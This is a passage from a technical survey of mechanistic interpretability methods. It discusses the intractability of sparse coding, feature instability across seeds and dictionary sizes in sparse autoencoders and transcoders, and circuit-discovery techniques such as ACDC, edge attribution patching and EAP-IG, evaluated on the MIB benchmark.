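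The proof turns a seating problem into a dictionary of features. Suppose 300 guests must sit at tables of three, and we have a list of the trios willing to sit together. We make one feature for each trio, a vector of 300 numbers with a 1 for each member and a 0 for everyone else. The activation to reconstruct has a 1 for every guest. A code of 100 features can include all 300 guests only if no two of its trios overlap, so an exact code of that size exists only if there is a seating plan. Deciding whether there is a plan is NP-complete.

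Natarajan showed that greedy search needs at most 18 · Opt · ‖A⁺‖² · ln(‖b‖/ε) features, rounded up, where b is the vector to reconstruct, ε is the allowed error and Opt is the smallest number of features that can reach an error of ε/2. The factor ‖A⁺‖² depends on the dictionary and is large when the features barely cover some part of the space. If this factor is 1 and the allowed error is a tenth of the vector's length, the limit is about 41 times Opt, which is too loose to guarantee a code short enough to read easily.

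Sparse codes are much easier to find for some dictionaries. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) cites a classic result from signal processing that if every small group of features is close to perpendicular, a sparse code is unique and can be recovered exactly. But checking whether a dictionary has this property is itself NP-hard, so researchers can't easily confirm that a trained SAE has it.

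Tillmann (2014), in *On the Computational Intractability of Exact and Approximate Dictionary Learning*, proved that finding the dictionary that gives the sparsest exact codes for a set of examples is NP-hard, even when the dictionary has only as many features as each example has numbers. Even getting within a large factor of the best sparsity is intractable, under an assumption somewhat stronger than P ≠ NP. The problem becomes trivial if the dictionary can have one entry per example, since each example can then be its own feature. Gao and colleagues similarly note that an infinitely wide SAE with one active feature could reconstruct everything perfectly without explaining anything. Low reconstruction error is therefore not enough to show that the features are good units.

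### What a single pass misses

An SAE's encoder computes a sparse code with one matrix multiplication and a cutoff instead of searching for one. The resulting loss of accuracy is called the amortisation gap. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proved that this gap cannot be zero for this kind of encoder, even when the sparse codes are recoverable in principle. Suppose any two features can be active together. To get one feature's coefficient right, the encoder needs a score for it that does not change when another feature's coefficient changes. All the scores must therefore be able to vary independently. But each score is a weighted sum of the same numbers in the activation, and there are more features than numbers, so the scores cannot all vary independently.

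O'Neill and colleagues compared an SAE with sparse coding, which solves an optimisation problem for each input. Their artificial data had 16 known features, three active at a time, compressed into 8 numbers. The correlation with the true codes was more than 10% higher for sparse coding than for the SAE. The gap was larger with 1,000 features compressed into 200 numbers.

The results on GPT-2 small were less clear. An encoder with an extra hidden layer had a normalised error of 0.055, against 0.061 for the SAE. Its features were also easier to describe, with a median score of 0.83 out of 1 for predicting activations from a short description, against about 0.6 for the SAE. The iterative method had a higher error, 0.070, but it used about half as many features per token, and O'Neill and colleagues had not optimised it for data on this scale.

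Matching pursuit is a common but slower alternative to the one-pass encoder. As *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) explains, it selects the best-matching feature, subtracts that feature's contribution, and repeats the process on the remainder. On x = (4, 3), it would select c, subtract 5c and leave nothing, so it would not count the overlap twice. In tests on Pythia-160M, *Beyond SAEs* (2026) found that matching pursuit took 20 to 64 times as much computation as a TopK encoder, depending on the measure used, and 84 to 256 times as much when the dictionary was four times larger.

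A better search helps only if the dictionary is good. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) kept the dictionaries of trained SAEs but replaced their encoders with an iterative search for each input. This did not meaningfully improve recovery of the true features, because the learned directions were wrong and no choice of coefficients could correct them. Training the dictionary together with the better search does not reliably fix the problem. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports that SAEs with matching pursuit reconstruct the activations of Gemma 2 2B better than ordinary SAEs, but that their individual features are worse at detecting known concepts.

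### How much the features leave out

The usual measure of reconstruction is the share of variance that the features leave unexplained. Li measured it for public SAEs on the small Pythia models. TopK SAEs left 6% to 7% unexplained on Pythia-160M and 10% to 17% on Pythia-70M. ReLU SAEs left 17% to 22% unexplained on a version of Pythia-70M.

Larger dictionaries reduce this share, but perhaps not to zero. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to the errors of their SAEs on GPT-4, and the fit was much better when the formula included a term that does not shrink as the dictionary grows. By that formula, however large the dictionary, about 20% of the variance would remain unexplained with 32 active features, and about 18% with 128. They suggest that some of this remaining error may be unstructured noise. Error like this, with no known pattern that would let us describe or bound it with little computation,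 is called structureless error.

Even a small share of the variance can greatly affect a model's predictions. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with reconstructions from their 16-million-feature SAE, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. Yet the same SAE scores 98.2% on a popular measure of fidelity, which compares the damage to the model's predictions with the damage from setting the whole activation to zero. Zeroing the activation is so destructive that even a poor reconstruction scores well.

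Some of this damage is easy to repair. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, added a short final stage of training that also penalises changes in the language model's predictions. This stage lasted 25 million tokens, at most a tenth of a typical training run, and removed 20% to 50% of the extra prediction error. The features then scored higher on some tests of usefulness and lower on others.

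### Different seeds, different features

An SAE's weights start at random values set by a seed. If SAEs recovered the network's own units, SAEs trained from different seeds should learn the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this with two SAEs of 32,768 features each, trained on the sixth MLP of Pythia-160M with the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. An algorithm paired each feature with one in the other SAE so that the pairs were as similar as possible overall. Similarity was measured by the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. A feature counted as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched the same counterpart with a cosine of at least 0.7.

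By this test, the SAEs shared 42% of their features. Two SAEs of about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, a larger model from Meta, shared only 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in any one of them had no match in the other eight.

Many of the unmatched features make sense to a person. One of them responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and that description predicts its activations with a score of 0.865 out of 1. The feature paired with it in the other SAE responds to short strings inside longer words, and the two directions have a similarity of only 0.10. A researcher who had trained only the second SAE would probably have missed the first feature. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up activations, not a complete list of the features a model "truly" uses. If so, two different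 dictionaries can both be useful, but a feature's absence from one of them is weak evidence that the model does not represent it.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed reply in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and counted how often each feature reappeared, matching features by their decoder directions alone. About 52% of features were stable (reappearing in at least 95% of the other runs), and about 10% were unstable (reappearing in at most 5%).

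Gerasimov and colleagues deleted four times as many unstable features as stable ones, because unstable features are active less often. Deleting the stable features still harmed both the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more. Automatically written descriptions of unstable features also mention substrings more than three times as often as descriptions of stable ones, which suggests that many unstable features respond to fragments of words.

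Gerasimov and colleagues attribute some of the instability to geometry. If several true directions lie in one plane, an SAE can describe the plane with many different sets of directions, and each seed may produce a different one. In an artificial dataset of 100 features, 20 of which lay in a shared plane, the SAEs recovered the other 80 in almost every run but each of the 20 in only about a quarter of runs. Groups of unstable features in GPT-2 also cover much the same region across seeds, so a researcher could study the region as a whole even if its individual features are arbitrary.

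This reply is convincing for typical text, but averages over such text are less informative about rare behaviour. The feature for Supreme Court citations would barely affect the average prediction, even though it could be essential to explaining how a model handles legal references.

The training method affects stability too. The table gives Gerasimov and colleagues' results for GPT-2 SAEs with 16,384 features. JumpReLU is a variant of ReLU in which each feature has its own learned threshold.

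| SAE type | Active features per token | Variance unexplained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 16.7% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 13.8% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 10.8% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 9.8% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 11.6% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 9.8% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

ReLU SAEs have the most stable features but the worst reconstruction. TopK SAEs become less stable as k grows. JumpReLU SAEs match the reconstruction of TopK with about a third as many unstable features. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found a sharper effect of k, with about 64% of features stable at k = 64 and 56% at k = 128, but almost none at k = 256.

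More training reduces the share of unstable features up to a point. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main setting, the share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. They also pooled features from several runs, kept those that reappeared most often and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It had fewer unstable features than an ordinary SAE and reconstructed activations almost as well, but building it requires training several SAEs.

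Someone with only one SAE can still estimate which features to trust. *Neighbor Crowding* combined six statistics from a single run into a ranking that placed a stable feature above an unstable one about 87% of the time, compared with 61% when ranking by how often each feature is active. Good descriptions are a poorer guide, because features can have them even when the SAE was trained on activations from a network with random weights.

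### Larger dictionaries

Researchers choose how many features an SAE learns, and changing that number changes the units. Paulo and Belrose describe earlier findings that one feature in a small SAE may become several more specific features in a larger one. A specific feature can also displace a general one. If an SAE has a feature for words that start with L and another for "lion", the L feature may stay inactive on "lion". Ablating the L feature to remove all information about initial Ls would then miss that word. Gerasimov and colleagues cite work by Leask and colleagues, who found that features vary with the size of the SAE and argued that SAEs do not give a canonical set of units.

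Minimality tests for circuits built from sparse autoencoder features depend on how finely the components are split, so two researchers who use dictionaries of different sizes may disagree about which components are superfluous even if neither has made a mistake.

Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained from different random seeds overlap less as the number of features grows. Shabalin and Piotrowski found the same for transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict an MLP layer's output from its input instead of reconstructing a single activation. Two transcoders with 32,000 features each had 9,800 in common (about 30%), while two with a million features each had 22,000 in common (about 2%).

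### When features turn out to be neurons

Most of the features that reappear in Shabalin and Piotrowski's smaller transcoders closely match a single neuron. They call a transcoder feature a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder directions both have a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with those of the same neuron. The 32,000-feature transcoders share 9,800 features, and 7,600 of these are neuron features. The million-feature transcoders share 22,000, and 10,500 of these, just under half, are neuron features.

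Neuron features are a minority of the dictionary but are active much more often than the rest. In the late layers of the smallest Gemma 3 model, with 1 billion parameters, they make up 6% of the dictionary and 58% of all feature activations. In the largest, with 27 billion, they make up 37% of the dictionary and 83% of activations. Shabalin and Piotrowski found similar clusters in 13 public transcoders for three model families, though neuron features are rare in the activations of early layers.

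Neuron features also seem to account for most of what a transcoder gets right about the layer's computation. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared how the MLP and the transcoder respond to small changes in their input. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the full transcoder scored about 0.3, its neuron features alone scored the same, and all its other features together scored about 0.05. In a case study of addition in Llama 3.1 8B, ablating neuron features' contributions reduced accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%.

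These results weaken the original case against neurons. Neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features at their strongest activations, but were harder to interpret over their full range. Shabalin and Piotrowski also used neurons as a sparse dictionary, keeping only the most active ones at each token and passing their output through a trained linear map. This preserved the model's predictions better than a transcoder did, although it reconstructed the MLP's output less accurately. Some of what transcoders learn may therefore improve reconstruction without affecting the model's behaviour.

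Many of the non-neuron features may depend more on the random seed than on the model. In Shabalin and Piotrowski's TopK transcoders, the encoder directions of these features stayed fairly close to their random starting values, with a median cosine similarity of 0.48, while those of neuron features moved almost completely away. Starting the encoder at neuron directions instead raised the share of features whose encoder direction resembled a neuron's from 11% to 92% and barely worsened reconstruction, so the same training objective permits very different dictionaries.

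But transcoders also find things that single neurons do not. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski found the best-matching unit and checked whether it was active on the phrase. It was for 75.6% of phrases when the units were transcoder features, and for almost none when they were neurons. In the example of the Russian word for "red", the transcoder combined two to four neurons into features that do stand for red, though Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how much the model uses such features. Their evidence comes mainly from MLP layers in models of up to 27 billion parameters, and they did not test SAEs on the residual stream, where there are no neurons to compare with.

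## Scoring components and searching for a circuit

After choosing their units, such as neurons, features or attention heads, researchers look for the ones that produce a given behaviour. Most write pairs of inputs that differ in one respect, choose a measure of the output, score every component by how much the measure depends on it, and use the scores to select a circuit. They then test whether the circuit is faithful.

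Hanna and colleagues apply this to subject–verb agreement. The original input, "The keys on the cabinet", should continue with a plural verb such as "are", and the altered input, "The key on the cabinet", with "is". The output measure is the probability of verbs that agree with the original subject minus the probability of those that don't. An edge matters if replacing its activation with the one from the altered input changes this measure. To test the finished circuit, the researcher makes this replacement for every edge outside it at once.

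Each score measures a single component, but the components of a circuit have to work together. This mismatch causes many of the problems in circuit searches.

### Removing edges one by one

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, introduced a greedy search called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). It starts from the whole network and removes edges as follows:

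1. Run the model on the altered inputs and store every activation.
2. Start at the output and take the edges that lead into it one at a time.
3. Replace the activation that the edge carries with the stored one, and run the model on the original inputs.
4. If this makes the predictions worse by less than a threshold τ, leave the edge out permanently. Otherwise, put it back.
5. Repeat this for each earlier node, working back to the input.

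Step 4 compares D(G‖H′) − D(G‖H) with τ. Here G is the full network, H is the circuit so far and H′ is H without the edge. D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of predicted probabilities is from another and is zero when they are identical.

One of the test tasks was Greater-Than, in which GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of them in a circuit that researchers had already found by hand. The 68 edges covered all five of that circuit's component types, but the full circuit is larger, with 262 edges in Conmy and colleagues' version.

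The threshold τ limits how much divergence each removal can add, but it doesn't directly limit the total. Another test used a small model with 1,377 edges that completes Python documentation. With τ = 0.005, ACDC removed 1,119 edges, so the threshold would have allowed a divergence of up to 5.6. The actual divergence was 0.33, because the average removal added far less than τ. With τ = 0.095, only 34 edges remained and the divergence was 1.2. Researchers therefore have to measure the final circuit's faithfulness separately, since τ gives little information about it. The order of removal can also affect the quality of the circuit. On a task about repeated sequences, ACDC found better circuits when it considered the attention heads in increasing order of their index.

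### A network that defeats single removals

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* describes a network small enough to check by hand. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and six components whose outputs it combines by XOR. The XOR of several values is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, so two equal values cancel out. Removing a component means setting its output to 0.

| Component | Its output | Network's output without it |
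|---|---|---|
| v₁ | x₂ | 0 |
| v₂ | x₁ | x₁ XOR x₂ |
| v₃ | x₁ | x₁ XOR x₂ |
| v₄ | x₁ XOR x₂ | x₁ |
| v₅ | x₁ XOR x₂ | x₁ |
| v₆ | 0 | x₂ |

The full network outputs x₂, because v₂ cancels v₃, v₄ cancels v₅, and v₆ adds nothing. A greedy search can remove v₆ but none of the others, whatever order it tries them in, because removing any one of them changes the output for some inputs. It stops at five components, although v₁ alone would be enough.

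Ranking the components by score doesn't help. Removing any one of v₁ to v₅ changes the output on exactly two of the four possible inputs, so all five have the same score.

The search could get unstuck by removing components in groups. Removing v₂ and v₃ together, and then v₄ and v₅ together, leaves v₁. But if the search removes v₁, v₂ and v₄ together, v₃ and v₅ remain. Their outputs, x₁ and x₁ XOR x₂, combine to give x₂, but neither is enough by itself, so the search would then be stuck at two components.

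These results correspond to three kinds of minimality:

- A circuit is *locally minimal* if removing any single component makes it unfaithful. The five-component circuit has this property.
- It is *subset-minimal* if removing any group of components, of any size, makes it unfaithful. The circuit {v₃, v₅} has this property, but the five-component circuit doesn't.
- It has the *smallest size* if no faithful circuit anywhere in the network has fewer components. Only {v₁} has this property.

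All three are stronger than quasi-minimality, which requires just one indispensable component. The minimal circuits in Adolfi and colleagues' open problem are subset-minimal.

Of the 64 subsets of this network's components, 16 are faithful circuits, meaning that they give the right output on every input. But a search that removes one component at a time, and must keep the circuit faithful at every step, cannot get from the larger faithful circuits to the smaller ones.

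Cancelling pairs of ordinary ReLU units cause the same problem. If a network outputs x plus 1,000 pairs of the form ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), a greedy search keeps all 2,001 units although one is enough. The number of pairs can be arbitrarily large, so there is no general limit on how much larger than necessary a locally minimal circuit can be.

Even local minimality takes more than one pass through the network, because a component that was necessary early in the search may become unnecessary later. Repeating the pass until no more components can be removed guarantees local minimality, but this can take up to n(n + 1)/2 tests for n components.

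A single pass guarantees subset-minimality if the faithfulness test is monotonic, meaning that adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. To see why, suppose the search returned a circuit C that contained a smaller faithful circuit. When the search tried removing a component of C that is outside the smaller circuit, everything in the smaller circuit was still present. By monotonicity, the test would have passed and the search would have removed that component.

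Ordinary tests of faithfulness are not monotonic, so a circuit that passes can fail once components are added. On indirect object identification (IOI), Wang and colleagues' 26-head circuit was less faithful than a simpler one without the backup heads, so the simpler circuit could pass a test that the larger one fails. Some searches based on formal verification use a stricter test that is monotonic under certain conditions.

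### Estimating every effect from gradients

ACDC has to run the model again for each edge, and it can't run all the tests in parallel because each one depends on earlier decisions. Attribution patching estimates the effect of every patch at once.

Suppose node u sends the activation z_u to node v on the original input and z′_u on the altered one. Patching this edge changes v's input by z′_u − z_u. Let L be the loss, which here is just the output measure with its sign reversed. If the change is small, its effect on L is roughly the change in v's input times the slope of L. The edge's score is therefore

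(z′_u − z_u)ᵀ ∇_v L(s)

where s is the original input and the gradient ∇_v L(s) lists the slope of L with respect to each number in v's input. The symbol ᵀ means that we multiply matching entries and add up the results. A single backward pass, which is the computation that developers use to train networks, gives the gradient at every node. Edge attribution patching (EAP), which Neel Nanda introduced in 2023, can therefore score all 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small with two forward passes and one backward pass.

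The formula assumes that the loss changes linearly with the activation, so it goes wrong where the loss curves. For example, suppose the output measure is min(a, 1), which rises with an activation a until a reaches 1 and then stays flat. The activation is 3 on the original input and 0 on the altered one. Patching it lowers the measure from 1 to 0, but the slope at a = 3 is zero, so the estimated change is −3 × 0 = 0 and the component looks irrelevant. If we swap the two inputs, the slope at a = 0 is 1, so the estimated rise is 3 when the true rise is 1.

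KL divergence causes a similar failure. On the original input, it compares the model's predictions with themselves, so it is at its minimum, where the slope is zero. EAP therefore gives every edge a score of zero.

Hanna and colleagues' version, EAP-IG, uses a technique called integrated gradients to reduce this problem. It averages the slope over m blends of the two inputs:

(z′_u − z_u)ᵀ · (1/m) Σₖ ∇_v L(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)), for k = 1 to m

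Here x and x′ are the original and altered inputs, as the lists of numbers the model uses to represent tokens. In the example above, if a rises evenly from 0 to 3 and m = 5, the five blends give a = 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3. The slope is 1 at the first of these and 0 at the others, so the average is 0.2 and the estimated change is −0.6. This is much closer to the true value of −1, and more steps bring it closer. Hanna and colleagues use five steps, so EAP-IG takes about five times as long as EAP.

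Averaging gives every blend the same weight, even if the activation hardly changes in one part of the path and changes a lot in another. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, correct this with a method called CEAP, which scores edges by their conductance. For a single number a in an activation, with K steps from the altered input (k = 0) to the original (k = K), the two scores are:

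Integrated gradients: ((a_K − a₀)/K) · Σₖ ∂M/∂a at step k

Conductance: Σₖ (∂M/∂a at step k) · (aₖ₊₁ − aₖ)

Both sums run from k = 0 to K − 1, and M is the output measure. Conductance multiplies each slope by the distance the activation moves in that step. An edge's score is the sum over all the numbers it carries.

The difference can change which component ranks higher. Suppose the output is a² + 0.8b, with a = x² and b = x, and the input x goes from 0 to 1. Patching a lowers the output by 1, and patching b lowers it by 0.8, so a matters more. With many steps, integrated gradients score a at only 0.67, because the output's slope with respect to a is small for most of the path, and score b at 0.8. Conductance gives 1 and 0.8, the same as patching.

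Wu and colleagues prove that conductance always ranks components correctly when the output is a sum of separate branches like these, and that integrated gradients do not always do so. Transformers add their components' outputs together in the residual stream, but later layers transform the sum nonlinearly. Wu and colleagues reply that any smooth function is approximately a sum of branches. That approximation holds for small changes, but patching often makes large ones. In their experiments, CEAP's circuits were about as faithful as EAP-IG's, and CEAP's main advantage was that its circuits varied less between data samples.

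The table compares the costs for one pair of inputs to GPT-2 small.

| Method | Cost |
|---|---|
| Patching every edge separately | about 32,491 forward passes |
| ACDC | up to about 32,491 forward passes, in sequence |
| EAP | 2 forward passes and 1 backward pass |
| EAP-IG or CEAP with 5 steps | about 5 times as much as EAP |

### Better estimates and better circuits

Hanna and colleagues compared EAP, EAP-IG and exact patching scores on six tasks in GPT-2 small. On IOI, circuits based on exact scores quickly passed a faithfulness of 0.8, while those based on gradients levelled off at about 0.6 when the measure was the logit difference.

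EAP did worst on subject–verb agreement. When it selected 100 or 200 edges, they included no complete path from input to output, so nothing was left after the researchers removed the edges that weren't on one. The other methods avoided this by giving a high score to the edge from the input to the first MLP, which the circuit needs.

But exact scores did not always produce the most faithful circuit. On a task that involved naming a word's category, such as completing "diamonds, and other" with "gems", EAP-IG with KL divergence found a fully faithful circuit of 2,000 edges, while EAP reached about half that faithfulness. Neither of the circuits based on exact scores was as faithful as the one from EAP-IG. Hanna and colleagues warn that the EAP-IG circuit may perform well partly because it omits components that work against the right answer.

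EAP-IG's scores correlate better with the exact scores than EAP's do, and its top 50 or so edges overlap more with the exact top edges. Among lower-ranked edges, its ranking is no closer to the exact one than EAP's. The errors in its estimates are about as large as EAP's, so they do not explain its advantage over EAP.

Exact patching is therefore a questionable standard for judging the estimates. It measures the effect of changing one edge while all the others stay the same, but in a circuit, thousands of other edges have changed too.

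### Backups and joint requirements

Testing components one at a time fails most clearly when one component can back up another. Suppose two components x and y feed into a node, and either one is enough to activate it. This is an OR gate, which a network can implement with a single ReLU as 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y). If both components are active, removing either one alone doesn't change the node's output, so both get a score of zero.

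Conmy and colleagues built a tiny transformer with this gate and tested three methods on it. ACDC found one of the two components. It removed the first one it tested because the other still worked, then kept the second. A method that ranks components by gradients found neither. A third, which uses gradient descent to learn which components to switch off, found one but also included several irrelevant ones.

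Researchers call it *noising* when they copy activations from the altered input into a run on the original, and *denoising* when they copy the other way. In Heimersheim and Nanda's toy example, denoising reveals backup components but misses AND gates, where the node needs both components.

The table shows the size of the effect for each gate when x and y are both 1 on the original input and 0 on the altered one. The last column shows the EAP-IG score with many steps, assuming x and y rise evenly together.

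| How the node combines x and y | Noising one | Denoising one | EAP-IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND: ReLU(x + y − 1) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| OR: 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y) | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Sum: x + y | 1 | 1 | 1 |

EAP-IG detects both components of the OR gate, because its path passes through inputs on which neither is fully active. This may be one reason it sometimes finds better circuits than exact patching. But its scores are the same for AND and OR, so they don't show whether a component is a backup or indispensable.

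Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, propose searching once with noising and once with denoising, then comparing the two circuits. They assign an edge to an AND gate if it appears only in the noising circuit, to an OR gate if it appears only in the denoising circuit, and to a sum if it appears in both. This takes two searches, whereas checking every pair of edges in GPT-2 small would require about 528 million tests, and checking larger groups would require far more.

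They checked these labels on IOI by removing one or two edges that lead into the same node. For AND edges, removing one did about as much damage as removing two. For OR edges, removing one did little damage. For sums, removing two did clearly more damage than removing one.

Because of these gates, a circuit that is good for one purpose can be bad for another. The smallest circuit that reproduces a behaviour needs every edge of each AND gate but only one edge of each OR gate, while the smallest set of edges whose removal disables the behaviour needs the reverse. Both need all the edges that contribute to sums. Most searches use noising, so they tend to find circuits that reproduce the behaviour. Removing such a circuit to switch off the behaviour may leave the backup edges of its OR gates working.

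The labels depend on the sizes of the two circuits. If the noising circuit is much larger, some edges from ordinary sums will appear only in that circuit, and the comparison will wrongly label them AND. Chen and colleagues therefore give both circuits about the same number of edges, which reduces the problem but does not guarantee correct labels.

Testing components one at a time can miss relevant ones, whether the test removes a component or restores it. Suppose a node needs any two of three components. Removing one leaves two, which is enough, and restoring one to an inactive network is not enough, so all three score zero on both tests. A greedy noising search would still find two of them, because after removing the first it has to keep the others.

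### Selecting edges from the scores

The simplest selection rule takes the highest-scoring edges, but these may not connect to one another. Hanna and colleagues use a greedy rule that starts at the output and works backwards, at each step adding the highest-scoring edge that leads into a node already in the circuit. This produced more faithful circuits than taking the highest-scoring edges overall.

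The rule also has to handle negative scores. Some components make the right answer less likely, as certain attention heads in GPT-2 small do for the correct name in IOI. If a search uses only the logit difference, removing these heads looks like an improvement. Conmy and colleagues found that ACDC missed them with this measure, and recovered them with KL divergence only when the threshold was very small. Ranking edges by the absolute value of their scores keeps such components, but can also select too many of them.

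Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, tested three changes to the selection rule, using scores from EAP-IG:

- *Filtering unstable edges.* They drew ten random samples from the data, scored every edge on each, and kept an edge only if its average score was clearly positive or clearly negative. In GPT-2 small on IOI, 9.1% of edges with non-negligible scores had a positive score on some samples and a negative score on others.
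- *Reserving places for positive edges.* They filled a fixed share of the circuit with the highest positive scores and the rest by absolute value.
- *Optimising the whole selection.* They replaced the greedy rule with integer linear programming, a method that finds the connected set of edges with the highest total score within a size limit.

The third change solves the selection problem exactly. In early experiments, it produced circuits with much higher total scores than the greedy rule did, but they were not much more faithful. Nikankin and colleagues take this as evidence that the scores differ from the edges' true importance. Part of the problem may be that edges have no fixed importance. In the XOR network, v₂ is indispensable when v₃ is present but harmful when v₃ is absent (if v₁, v₄ and v₅ remain), so no single number per component can rank all circuits correctly.

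Other researchers have changed the scores themselves. Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, combine the scores that several methods give each edge, for instance by taking the average, minimum or maximum. Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, look for whole paths from input to output instead of single edges. Paths make it easier to see how components work together in sequence, but their number grows exponentially with the depth of the network.

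### Tests on known circuits

Researchers can compare methods on circuits they already know because someone worked them out by hand or built them into a network. Conmy and colleagues tested three methods on five such circuits, measuring how well each method separated the edges inside the circuit from those outside. ACDC beat the other two methods on three of the five circuits.

The results depended heavily on the settings. Two of the networks were programs that a tool called tracr had compiled into transformer weights. ACDC recovered both circuits perfectly when it replaced activations with zeros, but did poorly when it used activations from altered inputs. On the Python documentation task, altered inputs worked better. With the same threshold, they gave a circuit of 98 edges and a divergence of 0.67, while zeros gave 177 edges and a divergence of 3.35.

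Handmade circuits are also an unreliable standard. The handmade circuit for Python documentation has 37 edges, and ACDC's 34-edge circuit closely matches it. However, both give a wrong answer a higher logit than the right one on average, with logit differences of −1.6 for the handmade circuit and −1.7 for ACDC's, while the full model's is 0.48. ACDC's 98-edge circuit resembles the handmade one less but reproduces the model's behaviour much better, with a difference of 0.32.

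Hanna and colleagues found a similar gap when they compared circuits for different tasks. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of components that two circuits share divided by the number in at least one of them. The circuit for naming a word's category and the circuit for naming a capital's country have an index of 0.58. The category circuit reaches a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit reaches only 0.2 on the category task.

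Networks with built-in circuits avoid the problem of human error. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used 16 of them, from a collection called InterpBench, to test CircuitLasso, a method that does no patching. CircuitLasso records activations on many inputs and uses linear regression to predict each component's activation from those of earlier components, with a penalty that removes weak connections. It matched the accuracy of EAP and EAP-IG in much less time. But it finds statistical dependencies, which can arise between components that do not influence each other, so Yin and colleagues describe its output as a map of dependencies rather than a measurement of causal effects.

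### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Most behaviours of trained language models have no known circuit, so researchers need a way to compare methods that doesn't rely on one. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), provides a common set of models and tasks. For each method, it plots faithfulness against circuit size and calculates two numbers from the curve. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The circuit–model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and lower is better.

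A method can score well on CPR by finding circuits that outperform the full model. EAP-IG with greedy selection has a CPR of 5.6 for IOI in Gemma-2 2B, which is possible because its circuits leave out components that make the right answer less likely. CMD penalises this, so it is the better metric for studying how the model behaves.

EAP-IG scored best on most of the benchmark's original models and tasks. In a 2025 contest based on the benchmark, entries that combined several methods or filtered out unstable components did particularly well, according to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025). EAP-IG was still the usual baseline in 2026, when Wu and colleagues and Yin and colleagues both described it as the state of the art.

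The next table gives Nikankin and colleagues' results on the benchmark's public test sets. "New" means integer linear programming, with reserved places for positive edges in the CMD column and filtering of unstable edges in the CPR column. MCQA is a set of multiple-choice questions, and ARC-E is the easy part of the AI2 Reasoning Challenge.

| Model and task | CMD, greedy | CMD, new | CPR, greedy | CPR, new |
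|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 0.0308 | 0.0294 | 2.49 | 2.51 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B, IOI | 0.0374 | 0.0370 | 2.27 | 2.51 |
| Gemma-2 2B, IOI | 0.0658 | 0.0760 | 5.62 | 5.45 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B, MCQA | 0.1846 | 0.1820 | 1.06 | 1.09 |
| Gemma-2 2B, MCQA | 0.0880 | 0.0907 | 1.88 | 1.91 |
| Gemma-2 2B, ARC-E | 0.0458 | 0.0451 | 1.91 | 1.89 |

The new rules improve four of the six results on each measure and worsen the other two. No change exceeds 16%, while the greedy rule's CMD varies sixfold between tasks and models. Filtering can also make a circuit match the model less closely. On the validation data for Qwen-2.5 and IOI, filtering alone raised the CMD from 0.025 to 0.285, although it cut the CMD for Gemma-2 on the same task by more than a third.

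## How errors build up when methods are chained

Many interpretability results come from several approximations used in sequence. A researcher might replace a model's MLPs with transcoders, use gradients to estimate how their features affect one another, discard the weaker connections and label what remains. Each step may look accurate when tested alone, but later steps build on the errors of earlier ones. Those errors can grow or cancel out, and measuring the accuracy of each step separately is not enough to tell which.

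### How fast errors can grow

Suppose we replace each layer of a network with an approximation. Let r be the most error that any layer adds, and let g be the largest factor by which a layer multiplies the error it receives. If eₖ is the error after k layers, then eₖ ≤ g·eₖ₋₁ + r. The first layer receives no error, so after n layers the total is at most

r(1 + g + g² + … + gⁿ⁻¹)

The table gives the results for 24 layers and r = 0.05, where an error of 1 is as large as the activation itself.

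| How the errors combine | g | Error after 24 layers |
|---|---|---|
| All in the same direction | 0.9 | 0.46 |
| All in the same direction | 1 | 1.2 |
| All in the same direction | 1.1 | 4.4 |
| Independent | 1 | 0.24 |
| Independent | 1.1 | 1.1 |

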